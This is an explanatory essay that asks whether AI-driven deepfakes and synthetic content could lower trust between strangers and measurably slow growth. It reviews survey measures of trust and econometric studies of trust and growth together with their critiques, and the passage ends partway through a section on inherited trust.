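# Could AI-driven loss of trust between strangers measurably slow economic growth?

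## What generalized trust is and how AI could connect it to growth

Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Since the 1990s, economists have reported that countries where more people hold this belief tend to be richer and, in many studies, to grow faster. Anyone can now use AI to produce convincing text, voices, images and video of invented people and events at almost no cost. Some writers expect that people surrounded by this content will come to trust one another less. If they do, economists might be able to use the earlier research to estimate the economic effect.

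### Kinds of trust

Nearly everyone trusts someone. In the southern Italian town that Edward Banfield studied in the 1950s and called Montegrano, people relied on their own families and presumed that everyone else, including politicians, was out for himself. In *Three forms of trust and their association*, Newton and Zmerli (2011) call trust in specific people or groups, such as relatives, friends or members of one's church, particular trust. General trust extends to people one has never met and who may be socially quite different. Using data from the World Values Survey, which questions people in dozens of countries every few years, they concluded that particular trust is probably necessary for general trust but does not guarantee it.

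Economists care mostly about generalized trust, because people in a large economy constantly deal with strangers. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, describe it as a default, meaning that people who have it trust others without background information and withdraw that trust only when someone proves them wrong.

Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, banks or the press. It overlaps with trust in strangers, but one can change without the other. The share of American adults who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018 and was still 34% in 2023–24, according to *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, an essay from the polling organization Pew Research Center (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025). Trust in the federal government fell much lower, to 17% in 2025, according to the Washington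 Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026). People who trust others are about twice as likely to trust the government as people who do not (22% against 11%). Silver and colleagues note, however, that researchers have not agreed on which kind of trust lowers the other.

Trust in the news and trust in AI systems are further removed from trust between strangers. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a survey of research, describes how inaccurate or manipulative AI content can make audiences skeptical of all media, including work by humans. But someone who stops believing videos may still expect a stranger to give honest directions. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) separates expectations about what an AI system can do from those about how it treats its users. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh,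 Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts and found slightly more trust than distrust in generative AI. A headline about "AI and trust" could refer to any of these kinds of trust, but neither paper's result bears directly on trust between strangers.

### The survey question and its weaknesses

Most of the evidence on generalized trust comes from one survey question, which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann wrote in 1948. Interviewers ask, "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted ..." The World Values Survey adopted the question in 1981, and other large surveys followed. American pollsters usually end it with "you can't be too careful in dealing with people."

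The trust share is the percentage of respondents who say most people can be trusted. In *Trust and Growth*, Roth (2024) excludes those who don't know or don't reply. If 380 people out of 1,000 choose the trusting answer, 570 choose the cautious one and 50 don't know, the trust share is 380 divided by 950, or 40%.

Trust varies widely between countries. In Roth's data for 75 countries between 1980 and 2015, the trust share averaged 67.9% in Norway, 39.8% in the United States and 3.5% in Trinidad and Tobago (based on only two observations). It can also change a lot within one country. In Greece it fell from 49.6% in 1985 to 9.9% in 2015, while in Denmark it rose from 51.7% in 1980 to 73.9% in 2015. Some values in these series are estimates, because pollsters visited different countries in different years and Roth filled gaps by interpolating and extrapolating.

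A more basic problem is that the two answers are not opposites, because a person can think most people are honest and still be careful. Brown and Horowitz (2019), in *Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording*, report a 2018 Pew experiment that randomly assigned about 1,250 Americans to each of several versions of the question. With the classic wording, 36% said most people can be trusted. When the alternative was that most people "cannot be trusted," 57% did. The gap between men and women also nearly disappeared, with 42% of men and 31% of women choosing trust under the classic wording and 57% and 56% under the other. The women in this sample seem to have been more cautious than the men without thinking worse of people. Brown and Horowitz concluded that the classic question may mix up trust and caution.

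This is a serious problem for measuring AI's effect. People who have read about cloned voices might start choosing the "careful" answer, which would lower the trust share even though their opinion of strangers, which it is meant to measure, had not changed.

The wording also limits which figures one can compare. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) puts trust at 83% in Sweden, 55% in the United States and 14% in Turkey, but its question uses the "cannot be trusted" alternative, so these figures are not comparable with Roth's. The main American series, the General Social Survey, has asked the classic question since 1972 but switched from mostly in-person to mostly online interviews after 2018. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, Pew left out the 2021 results because the switch had put their comparability in doubt.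 The switch came shortly before generative AI reached the general public, which makes it harder to compare trust before and after.

Respondents must also decide who "most people" are. Sturgis (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked people right after the trust question who had come to mind. Many had thought of people they knew personally, and they reported much higher trust than those who had pictured people in general. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* compares answers to the standard question in 51 countries with answers to separate questions about trust in insiders and outsiders. In 41 of the countries, "most people" mainly meant outsiders. But respondents in Confucian countries pictured a narrower circle and those in wealthy countries a wider one, and adjusting for this changed some national rankings dramatically. If people find it easier to trust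 a narrow circle, the standard question probably understates how much more people in rich countries trust strangers than people in poorer countries do.

A different objection, from Lin and Gelfand, is that people in many societies cooperate through long-standing mutual ties, and a question about unspecified others does not measure that kind of trust. A low trust share may therefore be a poor measure of how easily people there do business with partners they know.

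The best evidence that the question captures something real comes from an experiment with lost wallets, analyzed in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* by Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues. Researchers handed in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 40 countries, then counted how many recipients emailed the supposed owner within 100 days. Recipients were more likely to do so in countries with higher trust shares. Answers to a similar survey question, on whether "people have only the best intentions," did not predict how many wallets were reported.

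Wallet reporting also predicted differences in GDP between countries better than almost any of the survey measures did. This makes AI's effect harder to forecast, because belief in others' honesty and actual honesty go together across countries. A comparison of Norway with Trinidad and Tobago picks up both, but deepfakes might change only the belief. If actual honesty accounts for much of the economic benefit, a loss of trust that doesn't change how people behave would do less economic harm than the comparison between countries implies. Beliefs about honesty can differ from actual behavior. A University of Oxford (2025) summary of that year's World Happiness Report notes that people are much too pessimistic about whether a lost wallet would be returned.

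### Why trust could raise output

Roth, following the political scientist Paul Whiteley, lists three ways trust could make an economy more productive. One is by lowering the cost of transactions. Buyers and sellers bear the costs of checking each other, drafting contracts, monitoring delivery and going to court when a deal fails. The economist Douglass North counted these transaction costs as part of the cost of production. Two firms that trust each other can settle by phone a deal that would otherwise require lawyers, a deposit and an inspector, and they can spend the savings on something else.

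Trust may also ease collective action, meaning projects that succeed only if most people contribute, even though each person is tempted to leave the contributing to others. In the textbook case of overfishing, a crew has little reason to respect the catch limit if it expects every other boat to exceed it, but may hold back and help preserve the fishery if it expects others to do the same. Survey answers are consistent with this, though they record only what people say they would do. In the Pew data that Silver and colleagues present, 78% of people who trust others say they would save water or electricity if officials asked them to, compared with 64% of those who do not trust others.

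The remaining argument concerns principal-agent problems, in which an employer (the principal) depends on staff (the agents) whose effort is hard to observe. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, whose 1997 paper began the statistical work on trust and growth, argued that entrepreneurs who must watch their partners, employees and suppliers for cheating have less time to develop new products. Owners who trust their managers can also delegate more decisions, which may let firms grow larger.

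In theory, high trust could also slow growth. The economist Mancur Olson warned that stable societies accumulate groups that act together well and use that ability to lobby for privileges and block reform. High trust may also make people complacent, or help like-minded people get around rules that benefit everyone. In Roth's regressions, growth appears to be highest when a middling share of people trust others.

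### From synthetic content to GDP

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) explains why AI might disturb these arrangements. Banks, courts and employers have long accepted proof such as a familiar voice, a face in a video meeting or a plausible set of documents because it was hard to fake, but generative AI makes faking it easy. Some people will believe the fakes, others will stop believing genuine evidence, and firms will have to spend more on checking. Ferrara calls the added friction an "epistemic tax" on commerce.

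Getting from there to a measurable loss of growth takes a chain of four links:

1. Synthetic content spreads until people regularly meet it or hear about it.
2. The trust share falls as a result, by some number of points.
3. Output responds to the fall.
4. The response is large enough to see in economic data.

Research on trust and growth concerns the step from trust to output. Economists summarize it with a trust coefficient, the change in yearly growth, in percentage points, that goes with one more point of trust share:

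change in yearly growth = trust coefficient × change in trust share

With a coefficient of 0.05, a round number chosen only for illustration, yearly growth would be 0.2 percentage points lower if AI reduced the trust share by 4 points, and 0.05 points lower if AI reduced it by 1 point. If the true causal coefficient were zero, no drop in trust, however large, would slow growth through this channel.

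Part of Ferrara's tax does not depend on a loss of trust. A bank that adds a second check to every large transfer pays for it whether or not its customers think worse of strangers. These verification costs reduce output directly, and a trust coefficient does not measure them. Checking might even protect trust, if it keeps people from being cheated.

### Level effects and growth effects

A fall in trust could harm an economy in two ways that look identical at first. One is what economists call a level effect. Suppose the fall in trust makes the economy 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and this loss builds up evenly over ten years. Growth is about 0.2 points lower during those years, say 1.8% a year instead of 2%, and then returns to 2%. The economy stays 2% smaller, but the gap stops widening.

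With a growth effect, the loss gets larger every year. If yearly growth stayed at 1.8% instead of 2%, the economy would be about 2% smaller than otherwise after ten years, nearly 4% after twenty and more than 9% after fifty.

An economist looking only at the first decade would see the same 0.2 points in both cases. So a coefficient estimated over ten or twenty years does not by itself justify a fifty-year forecast, and the choice between the two readings can matter more than the coefficient's exact size.

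### What the statistics can and cannot establish

A regression finds the formula that best fits a set of data. Roth's formula predicts a country's growth in income per person from its trust share, its income at the start of the period, its level of education and the price of investment goods. The coefficient on trust is how much faster countries grew, on average, for each extra point of trust share, when the other three factors were equal. This pattern alone doesn't show that raising or lowering trust would change growth. Economists use the term identification for showing that it would.

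One obstacle is reverse causality, since prosperity may change trust. Pew questioned the same Americans in 2020 and 2025, and Silver and colleagues found that those who did not live comfortably were more likely to have lost trust. Trust and growth may also share a cause, such as good institutions. Lin and Gelfand cite an experiment in which participants who had experienced corruption-deterring institutions in a simulation afterwards placed more trust in strangers. Honest courts presumably help business too, so a country that has them could have both high trust and high growth even if trust did nothing for the economy.

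Economists have two main tools against these problems. One is an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts trust and affects the economy only through trust, so any difference in growth that lines up with it must have come through trust. Knack and Keefer used, among other things, the number of law students, reasoning that distrustful societies need more lawyers. But law students could affect growth in another way, since a country that sends its best graduates to law school may end up with fewer engineers. The data cannot fully settle whether such an assumption holds, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible.

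Country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time. The economist asks whether Norway grew faster in the years when Norwegians trusted more, rather than whether Norway grows faster than Trinidad and Tobago. This removes the effect of anything about Norway that stays constant, such as its geography or religious history. It also removes the large differences in trust between countries, leaving smaller changes over time that surveys measure imprecisely.

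Fixed effects also don't control for factors that change over time. Greece's trust share was 9.9% in 2015, during a debt crisis that could easily have depressed both trust and growth. Roth tries to reduce this problem by matching trust in a given year with growth over the next five years, so that trust is measured before the growth. That helps, but a slump that has already begun can lower both current trust and growth for several years afterwards.

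### Three views of the cost

Some argue that the link between trust and growth is strong enough that an AI-driven fall in trust would noticeably slow growth. Critics of the underlying research say economists have not shown that trust causes growth, so their coefficients cannot be used to estimate how much a fall in trust would slow it. Others doubt that AI will much reduce trust in strangers, because they expect people and markets to learn to deal with synthetic content.

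## The case that losing trust would slow growth noticeably

Economists who expect a large slowdown point out that nearly every deal requires some trust. Customers pay for goods before they arrive, and suppliers ship on credit. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that a lack of mutual confidence could plausibly explain "much of the economic backwardness in the world." Algan and Cahuc quote him at the start of *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), where they try to measure the effect.

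The political scientist Francis Fukuyama applied the idea to whole societies in his 1995 book *Trust*. In Roth's summary, Fukuyama argued that high-trust communities depend less on detailed contracts and legal rules and have less need to force people to cooperate. He also thought low trust keeps firms small.

These arguments explain why losing trust should cost something, but only data can show whether the cost is 0.1% of output or 10%.

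### Growth in more and less trusting countries

Knack and Keefer's *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997) compared growth in 29 market economies between 1980 and 1992. With controls much like Roth's, growth was about 0.8 percentage points a year faster where the share of people who trust others was 10 points higher (Roth reports the coefficient as 0.082). Over twelve years, that adds up to an income about 10% higher.

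Knack and Keefer also checked whether membership in clubs and associations could explain the result. The political scientist Robert Putnam had used membership to measure social capital, roughly the habits and ties that help people cooperate. Countries where more people joined groups were neither more trusting nor more successful economically. That makes it more likely that the benefit comes from people's beliefs about strangers than from sociability in general.

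The timing of the surveys was a weakness. The trust figures for eight of the 29 countries came from 1990–93, at the end of the growth period they were supposed to explain, so growth might have raised trust. Knack and Keefer replied that trust hardly changes. Countries' trust levels in the first and second rounds of surveys had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a late figure is a reasonable substitute for an early one. But countries may still have become trusting long ago because they were already doing well.

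To deal with reverse causality, they used two instrumental variables, the number of law students and a measure of how widely a country's people share an ethnicity and language. The reasoning behind the second is that people trust more readily when most of those they meet are like themselves. With these instruments the coefficient was 0.086, no smaller than before, whereas one would expect it to shrink if growth had been creating much of the trust.

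This is reassuring only if ethnic makeup has no other effect on growth, and it may well have one. William Easterly and Ross Levine reported in 1997 that ethnically divided countries grow more slowly, and that ethnic division is correlated with several government policies that economists have linked to growth. If divided countries choose worse policies, the effect of low trust estimated with this instrument includes some of the damage from those policies.

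### How checking lowers output and investment

Knack and Keefer left open how trust affects growth. In *Trust and Growth* (2001), Zak and Knack proposed a mechanism and modeled it mathematically.

In their model everyone saves and can invest only through a broker. The broker alone knows what the investment earned, so he can report a lower figure and keep the difference. Each saver gets a random broker for a single deal, so the broker has no long relationship with the client to protect.

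When the investment matures, the saver finds out what kind of person the broker is and decides how much time to spend checking up on him. Any time spent on this is time away from paid work:

time working + time checking = 1

The saver's income before taxes is then

income = wage × time working + share kept × investment return

The share the saver keeps ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the broker hands over everything. It rises as the saver spends more time checking on the broker, though each extra hour recovers less than the one before. It also rises with better formal institutions, such as courts and financial regulators, and with stronger informal penalties, such as guilt or being shunned. It falls with social distance, because Zak and Knack assume that brokers cheat more when the saver is less like them.

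A sensible saver keeps checking on her broker until another hour would recover less money than she could earn by working. Suppose she earns $30 an hour, and the first hour of checking recovers $80, the second $40 and the third $20. She checks for two hours. If the courts then become less reliable and brokers cheat more, the third hour might recover $35, and she will spend that hour checking too. The $35 only moves from the broker to her, so the economy loses what she would have produced by working that hour.

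Zak and Knack define trust as all the time that people do not spend checking on others. This is broader than the belief that surveys measure. In their model, someone who thinks brokers are crooks but relies on the courts to punish them, instead of checking on them, counts as trusting.

Low trust reduces output immediately, because people work less. It also reduces investment. Savers decide how much to invest before they know which broker they will get, and large social differences make the loss from cheating harder to predict, so savers who dislike risk invest less. Firms then have less capital in the next period, and growth slows.

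In most economies, a loss of trust would lower the level of output, and growth would slow only until the stock of capital had adjusted to the lower rate of investment. The exception is what Zak and Knack call a low-trust poverty trap, where trust falls so far that people save too little for the economy to grow at all.

The model also links inequality to lower trust. People with low wages lose less pay when they take time off to check, and Zak and Knack assume that low earners' checking responds more strongly to a change in pay. If discrimination moves income from a poorly paid majority to a well-paid minority, the majority spends more extra time checking than the minority saves. Very well-paid people may accept being cheated rather than check.

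### What Zak and Knack found in 41 countries

To test the model, Zak and Knack added 12 countries to Knack and Keefer's 29, many of them poorer. Trust shares ran from 5.5% in Peru to 61.2% in Norway. Investment between 1970 and 1992 was higher by nearly 1% of GDP for every 7 additional percentage points of trust. Annual growth was almost one percentage point higher for every 15 additional points (a coefficient of 0.063).

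Zak and Knack used the percentages of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians in each country as instruments. Earlier researchers had argued that these religions have strong hierarchies, which discourage trust between ordinary people. The coefficient with these instruments was 0.060. The instruments also passed an overidentification test, which checks whether different instruments lead to similar answers. But instruments can also agree because they share a flaw. If religion affects schooling or the way people do business, all three percentages could bias the estimate in similar ways.

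In Zak and Knack's model, trust raises growth mainly by increasing investment, but their results only partly support this. When they compared countries with equal rates of investment, the trust coefficient fell from 0.063 to 0.045, so investment accounts for less than a third of the association between trust and growth. They suggest that investment statistics miss some kinds of investment, such as spending on new ideas, or that trust also helps growth in other ways.

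Zak and Knack found that countries where businesspeople considered contracts easier to enforce grew faster, but the estimated benefit of enforceable contracts fell by more than half once they took trust into account. The estimated effects of corruption and income inequality also shrank. They conclude that good institutions and social equality raise growth partly by building trust. If they are right, a loss of trust could cancel some of the benefit of good courts even if the courts did not change.

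One of their results weakens the case for rich countries. They expected trust to be especially useful to poor countries, which have the most to gain from new investment, so they let the trust coefficient vary with a country's income in 1970. The coefficient is about 0.06 at the average income in their sample, about $5,900 a person. It falls to about 0.02 at $10,000 and reaches zero a little below $12,000. Taken literally, this means that the richest countries of 1970 gained little or no growth from extra trust. The sample is small and the numbers are imprecise, but applying the average coefficient of 0.06 to the United States or Germany ignores this pattern.

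### Regions that share national laws

Comparisons between countries mix the effects of trust with those of other national differences, such as laws. *Culture and institutions* (Tabellini, 2010) avoids much of this problem by comparing regions within the same European country. Northern and southern Italy, for example, have had the same legal system for about 150 years. Yet judges in the south take much longer to decide civil cases, although they have the same career path and their courts have similar staff (Tabellini, 2005, *Culture and Institutions*, an earlier version of the study).

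The 2005 version covers 69 regions in eight countries: Belgium, France, Germany (without the former East), Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. Tabellini combined four survey answers into one measure of culture. A region scored higher if more of its people trusted others, felt in control of their lives, or wanted children to learn respect for other people. It scored lower if more of them wanted children to learn obedience.

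A prosperous region might develop this kind of culture *because* it is prosperous, so Tabellini looked for causes in the distant past. One of his instruments was the literacy rate around 1880. The other was how far laws and representative bodies had restrained a region's rulers, which he scored from 1 to 7 at five dates between 1600 and 1850. Many of these regions belonged to separate states at the time. He proposed that people who live under arbitrary rule learn to mistrust strangers, and that families pass this attitude on long after the regime has gone.

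He first used the historical variables to predict each region's present culture, then tested whether the part of culture they predicted could explain output per person in 1995–2000. In both steps he compared only regions of the same country and adjusted for school enrollment in 1960 and the size of the urban population around 1850.

Regions with a history of illiteracy and unrestrained rulers scored lower on Tabellini's combined measure of culture and were poorer. In the regressions without instruments, the cultural gap between Lombardy, in the north, and a typical southern Italian region corresponds to an income difference of about a third of the European Union average, or almost half of the actual difference between them. The estimated effect was larger with instruments, and trust also had a large effect when Tabellini used it alone in place of the combined measure.

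The relationship weakens without Italy, whose regions differ more than those of any other country in the sample. Tabellini also acknowledges a weakness in his instruments. Bad rulers may have built fewer roads and railways, for example, which could still make a region poorer today, whatever its people believe. *Does Culture Cause Economic Development?* (2012) reassesses his evidence and rejects his causal conclusion on the ground that one instrument is invalid and the other too weak.

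### Trust that immigrants' descendants inherited

Algan and Cahuc also objected that Tabellini's historical variables give each region a single fixed value, so some permanent feature of the region, such as its geography, could have caused the illiteracy, the distrust and the poverty. To rule this out, a researcher has to see whether income changes when trust changes. But comparable surveys of trust in different countries began only in the 1980s, so Algan and Cahuc looked for traces of earlier levels of trust in living people.

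They begin with two equations. Without the constants, the equation for a country's income per person in a given period is

income = a × trust + b × other factors + country effect + period effect + error

They want to know the coefficient *a*. The other factors, such as past income and political institutions, change over time. The country effect is a country fixed effect, and the period effect removes anything that affected all countries at once. If they estimated this equation with current trust, an unmeasured cause could distort the estimate of *a*. People in a safer country, for instance, may both trust more and work more productively.

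The other equation describes where trust comes from:

trust = c × previous generation's trust + d × other factors + country effect + period effect + error

People inherit part of their trust from the previous generation and get part from their present surroundings. Today's prosperity can't have caused the inherited part, because that part is older. Algan and Cahuc estimate trust's effect on income by using inherited trust in place of current trust in their equation. They assume that the previous generation's trust affects current income only through current trust.

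Algan and Cahuc measured inherited trust with the General Social Survey, which asks Americans both the trust question and where their ancestors came from. They compare Americans of different ancestry who have the same age, sex, education, income, employment status and religion. If those of Italian descent trust less than those of Swedish descent, Algan and Cahuc attribute the difference to attitudes that their families brought from Italy and Sweden.

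Algan and Cahuc use the date of immigration to measure inherited trust at different times. Any trust that Italian immigrants passed on to a daughter born in the United States in 1905 came from the Italy of 1905 or earlier, because they had left by then. Algan and Cahuc use the daughter's answer about trust to measure inherited trust for 1935. They count a man born to Italian immigrants in 1950 towards inherited trust for 2000. For grandchildren and great-grandchildren of immigrants, they use later birth dates. They always aim for a gap of at least 25 years between the family's departure and the income they want to explain.

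Algan and Cahuc used answers that about 11,000 Americans gave between 1977 and 2004. These people had 24 origins: 20 European countries, Canada, Mexico, India, and Africa as a whole. The estimate of inherited trust in 1935 therefore comes from people interviewed at least four decades later.

By this measure, trust changed a great deal over the century. For 1935, Americans of French descent were 4 percentage points more likely to trust others than Americans of Swedish descent, but for 2000 they were about 10 points less likely. Algan and Cahuc suggest, without testing either explanation, that the world wars damaged trust in much of Europe while Sweden stayed out of them, and that Sweden's labor conflicts ended in an agreement that led to its welfare state.

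To check whether descendants' trust reflects trust in their ancestral countries, Algan and Cahuc compared inherited trust for 2000 with surveys from those countries at about the same time. When trust in the ancestral country was 10 points higher, trust among descendants was about 4.6 points higher. When Algan and Cahuc assigned people an ancestral country at random, the relationship disappeared, as expected.

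Algan and Cahuc also expected inherited trust for 1935 to be a poor match for the home countries in 2000, because trust had changed in between. The relationship was not statistically significant, but the estimate was almost as large, at 4.2 points, and differed mainly in being much less precise. This makes it weaker evidence of change than they suggest.

With two dates for each origin, the country fixed effects turn the analysis into a comparison of changes. Countries that gained inherited trust relative to Sweden between 1935 and 2000 also gained income relative to Sweden. In the most cautious of the main estimates, which adjusts for earlier income and for how democratic each country was, one more point of inherited trust goes with about $239 more income per person, in 1990 prices.

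Algan and Cahuc use this to calculate how much richer each place would have been in 2000 with Sweden's level of inherited trust. Their column for VoxEU, an economics website, gives results from a different version of the study, which covers 30 countries from 1949 to 2003.

| | Gain in income per person with Sweden's inherited trust |
| --- | --- |
| **24 origins, 1935–2000 (Algan and Cahuc)** | |
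| United Kingdom | 6% |
| Germany | 7% |
| France | 11% |
| Italy | 17% |
| Mexico | 59% |
| Russia | 69% |
| Africa | 546% |
| **30 countries, 1949–2003 (VoxEU)** | |
| France and the United Kingdom | 5% |
| Africa and India | more than 100% |

The figure for Africa is enormous partly because the equation assigns a point of trust the same dollar value everywhere. France's gap of about 10 points is worth some $2,400 a person, a modest addition to a French income. Africa's gap of about 30 points is worth around $7,000, several times what the average African earned. Also, most Americans who report African ancestry descend from enslaved people, not recent immigrants, so their answers probably reflect their treatment in the United States more than attitudes in Africa. The overall result holds when Algan and Cahuc leave Africa out.

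The estimates for Western Europe are easier to believe and still large. If trust accounts for a tenth of French income, it matters about as much as many things governments spend decades trying to improve. Algan and Cahuc conclude that inherited trust explains most of the income differences between Sweden and other developed countries. In poorer countries, initial income and permanent national characteristics matter more.

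They also tested inherited attitudes to hard work, big business, redistribution and working women. None of these explained the changes in income, and adding them one at a time did not remove the effect of trust. When they required a gap of at least 50 years instead of 25, the effect remained but was smaller. When they compared 1910 with 2000, using 15 origins, the estimate fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero once they adjusted for both earlier income and political institutions.

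These are level effects of changes in trust over two or three generations. A point of inherited trust also differs from a point of trust share, because differences in trust between descendant groups are only about half as large as those between the countries their families came from.

### Extending the argument to AI

If these studies are right, AI could slow growth by making forgeries cheap, and so making it harder to tell honest strangers from frauds. People would become warier, spend more time checking and invest less, which would hurt the economy in the way Zak and Knack describe. Ferrara makes this kind of argument in describing an "epistemic tax" on commerce.

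The damage might also outlast the forgeries. Algan and Cahuc cite theoretical work by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales showing that even a temporary change in the rewards for trusting people can alter trust deeply. If parents who were cheated teach their children to be suspicious, a few bad years of AI fraud could lower trust for a generation, even among people who never encountered a deepfake.

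The original studies leave several steps of this argument untested, and none of them examined forgery. In Zak and Knack's model, trust changes with social distance, institutions, wages and wealth, and it isn't obvious what would happen if forgery were added. If AI makes cheating more common but an hour of checking still exposes it, savers would check more, as they do when courts are weak. If the fakes are so good that checking no longer works, savers have less reason to check. Trust as Zak and Knack define it would then rise, even though savers lost more money to dishonest brokers. Investment could fall in both cases, but a survey of trust might not be enough to explain why.

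The studies also provide little evidence about the effects of a rapid loss of trust. Knack and Keefer, like Zak and Knack, could use survey answers from the end of their growth periods only because trust barely changed from one decade to the next. They compared countries that had probably differed in trust for a long time, and did not observe how growth changes when trust in a single country drops by several points in a few years. Algan and Cahuc did study change, but over 65 years that included a world war and the rise and fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Such events can reduce both trust and income, and adjusting for past income and political institutions may not fully separate the effect of trust from the effects of those events.

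Algan and Cahuc's results are also difficult to apply to AI. They focused on inherited trust because current conditions can't affect it, but AI would first affect the part of trust that does respond to current conditions. Their estimate would apply directly only if the wariness lasted long enough for parents to pass it on to their children. Until then, using the estimate requires assuming that a recent loss of trust does as much harm as an inherited one.

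Finally, all of these studies compare places. Part of a trusting country's advantage may come from attracting investment and business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If so, a country would lose that business to competitors if trust fell only there. But synthetic content is spreading almost everywhere at once, and if trust fell equally in all countries, none would lose business to another for this reason. Growth in each country would then slow less than the comparisons suggest.

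## The case that the research does not show trust causes growth

Most critics of this research accept that trusting countries tend to be richer, but doubt that trust made them rich. They also object that the estimated effect of trust on growth changes with the countries, years and methods an economist chooses, which makes it a poor basis for predicting how much a loss of trust would slow growth.

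### Results that depend on a few countries

Knack and Keefer had only 29 countries and Zak and Knack had 41, so a few unusual countries could have produced the whole pattern. In 2004 Beugelsdijk, de Groot and van Schaik reran the regressions with other control variables and other measures of education, and checked how much Zak and Knack's 12 extra countries had mattered. Roth reports that they found Zak and Knack's result moderately to highly robust, but Knack and Keefer's robust only in a very limited sense. They were more worried about poor data than poor statistical methods, and they still concluded that trust helps explain economic performance.

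Berggren, Elinder and Jordahl, in a 2008 paper subtitled *A Shaky Relationship*, studied trust and growth in 63 countries during the 1990s. With every country included, they found a coefficient of 0.062, almost the same as Zak and Knack's. They then looked for outliers using least trimmed squares, a method that fits the formula to the countries that follow the general pattern most closely. After they removed the outliers, above all China, trust was statistically significant in only 10% of their 1,140 regressions. If trust had no connection with growth, about 5% would pass the same test by chance. The average coefficient was half as large as in earlier work, which would make it roughly 0.03 or 0.04.

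China had a high trust share and grew very fast in the 1990s, so including it makes the link between trust and growth look stronger. But its trust share is hard to interpret, because respondents in Confucian countries tend to think of a narrower circle of people when asked about "most people." A defender could argue that economists shouldn't drop a large country for being unusual, but a claim about the whole world should not depend on including China.

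Berggren and colleagues concluded that trust's "importance seems to be more limited and uncertain than previously claimed," not that trust is useless. If a coefficient of 0.03 fails a significance test, the data can't be used to distinguish it from zero, but that doesn't show that the true coefficient is zero.

### Trust measured after the growth

Knack and Keefer took some of their trust figures from the end of the period whose growth they wanted to explain. Zak and Knack used some surveys from 1995–97, although their growth figures stopped in 1992. The researchers may therefore have attributed growth to trust that came after it.

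Both pairs of economists defended themselves by citing the correlation of 0.91 between the first two rounds of surveys. Roth explains that this is a weak defense because a correlation only shows whether countries keep their positions relative to one another. If trust fell by ten points in every country, the correlation would be 1. Trust is also less stable outside rich countries. Among 23 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the correlations between survey dates average more than 0.79, but among countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa they can be only slightly above 0.42.

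This makes the early estimates hard to apply to AI. If trust hardly ever changes, it matters little that the surveys were late, but AI may not be able to lower trust either. If trust does change, AI might lower it, but the early coefficients may then partly measure growth's effect on trust.

### How growth changes trust

Economists who have studied the reverse effect, of income on trust, disagree about whether it is positive or negative. In *Does economic prosperity breed trust?*, Brückner summarizes his 2015 study with Alberto Chong and Mark Gradstein. To rule out trust as the cause of income changes, they used changes driven by the world oil price. When the price rises, a country gains in proportion to the oil it exports, regardless of how much its citizens trust one another. Using this instrument with country fixed effects and six rounds of the World Values Survey, they found that a 1%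 rise in national income made a person about one percentage point more likely to trust others.

Brückner offers two explanations for why prosperity might increase trust. People may be able to risk trusting strangers only once they are better off, or they may take prosperity as a sign that their fellow citizens are trustworthy. If trust also raises income, the two could reinforce each other.

The estimate is too large to be a general rule. Income per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1972, after inflation, even though the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted has fallen by 12 points.

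Sarracino and Slater (2024), in *The trust paradox*, combined 23 international survey projects into a series running from 1981 to 2017. Richer countries had more trust, which is the usual pattern, but within each country over time, trust fell as income grew. In their main regression, which covers 94 countries, a 1% rise in income per person goes with a fall of about 0.1 points in the trust share. Their preferred estimate, which uses instrumental variables, is a fall of 0.18 points. Applied to American growth since 1973, this estimate predicts a drop in trust from 44% to about 40%, but the actual figure in 2017 was 33%.

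They used exports and capital per worker as instruments for growth, assuming that neither affects trust except through growth. Both choices are open to challenge. Rising trade can close factories and embitter their workers, even while the country gets richer. And Zak and Knack argued that trust increases investment, in which case trust would partly determine the amount of capital. This second flaw would probably hide a negative effect of growth on trust rather than create one.

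The two results may differ because they concern different places and different kinds of growth. Brückner and his coauthors measured the effect of growth from oil money, which matters most in countries that export a lot of oil. Sarracino and Slater measured the effect of growth from investment and trade, and their negative effect is statistically significant only in high-income countries. In low-income countries the estimate is positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The negative effect is also clear only in periods when a country's income inequality was above its own average. Sarracino and Slater suggest that unequal growth makes people compete and compare themselves with others, and leaves them with fewer shared experiences. So a windfall that reaches most people in a poor country might raise trust, while a boom that mainly benefits the richest people in a rich country might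 lower it.

Reverse causality can bias estimates of trust's effect on growth in either direction. The early studies exaggerated the effect if prosperity raises trust, but may have understated it if growth erodes trust.

Sarracino and Slater also describe a theory, called defensive growth, in which losing trust raises GDP. People who no longer trust each other hire lawyers and draw up complicated contracts, and this spending counts toward GDP. Distrust could then make people worse off without reducing measured growth by the same amount.

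### Problems with inherited trust

Algan and Cahuc designed their study to avoid reverse causality by using the trust that Americans inherited from immigrant ancestors. Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, object that the 1935 figures rest on tiny samples for most ancestral groups. If 50 people represent a country and 40% of them trust others, the true share could be 14 points higher or lower. Algan and Cahuc estimated a gap of only 4 points between Americans of French and Swedish descent for 1935.

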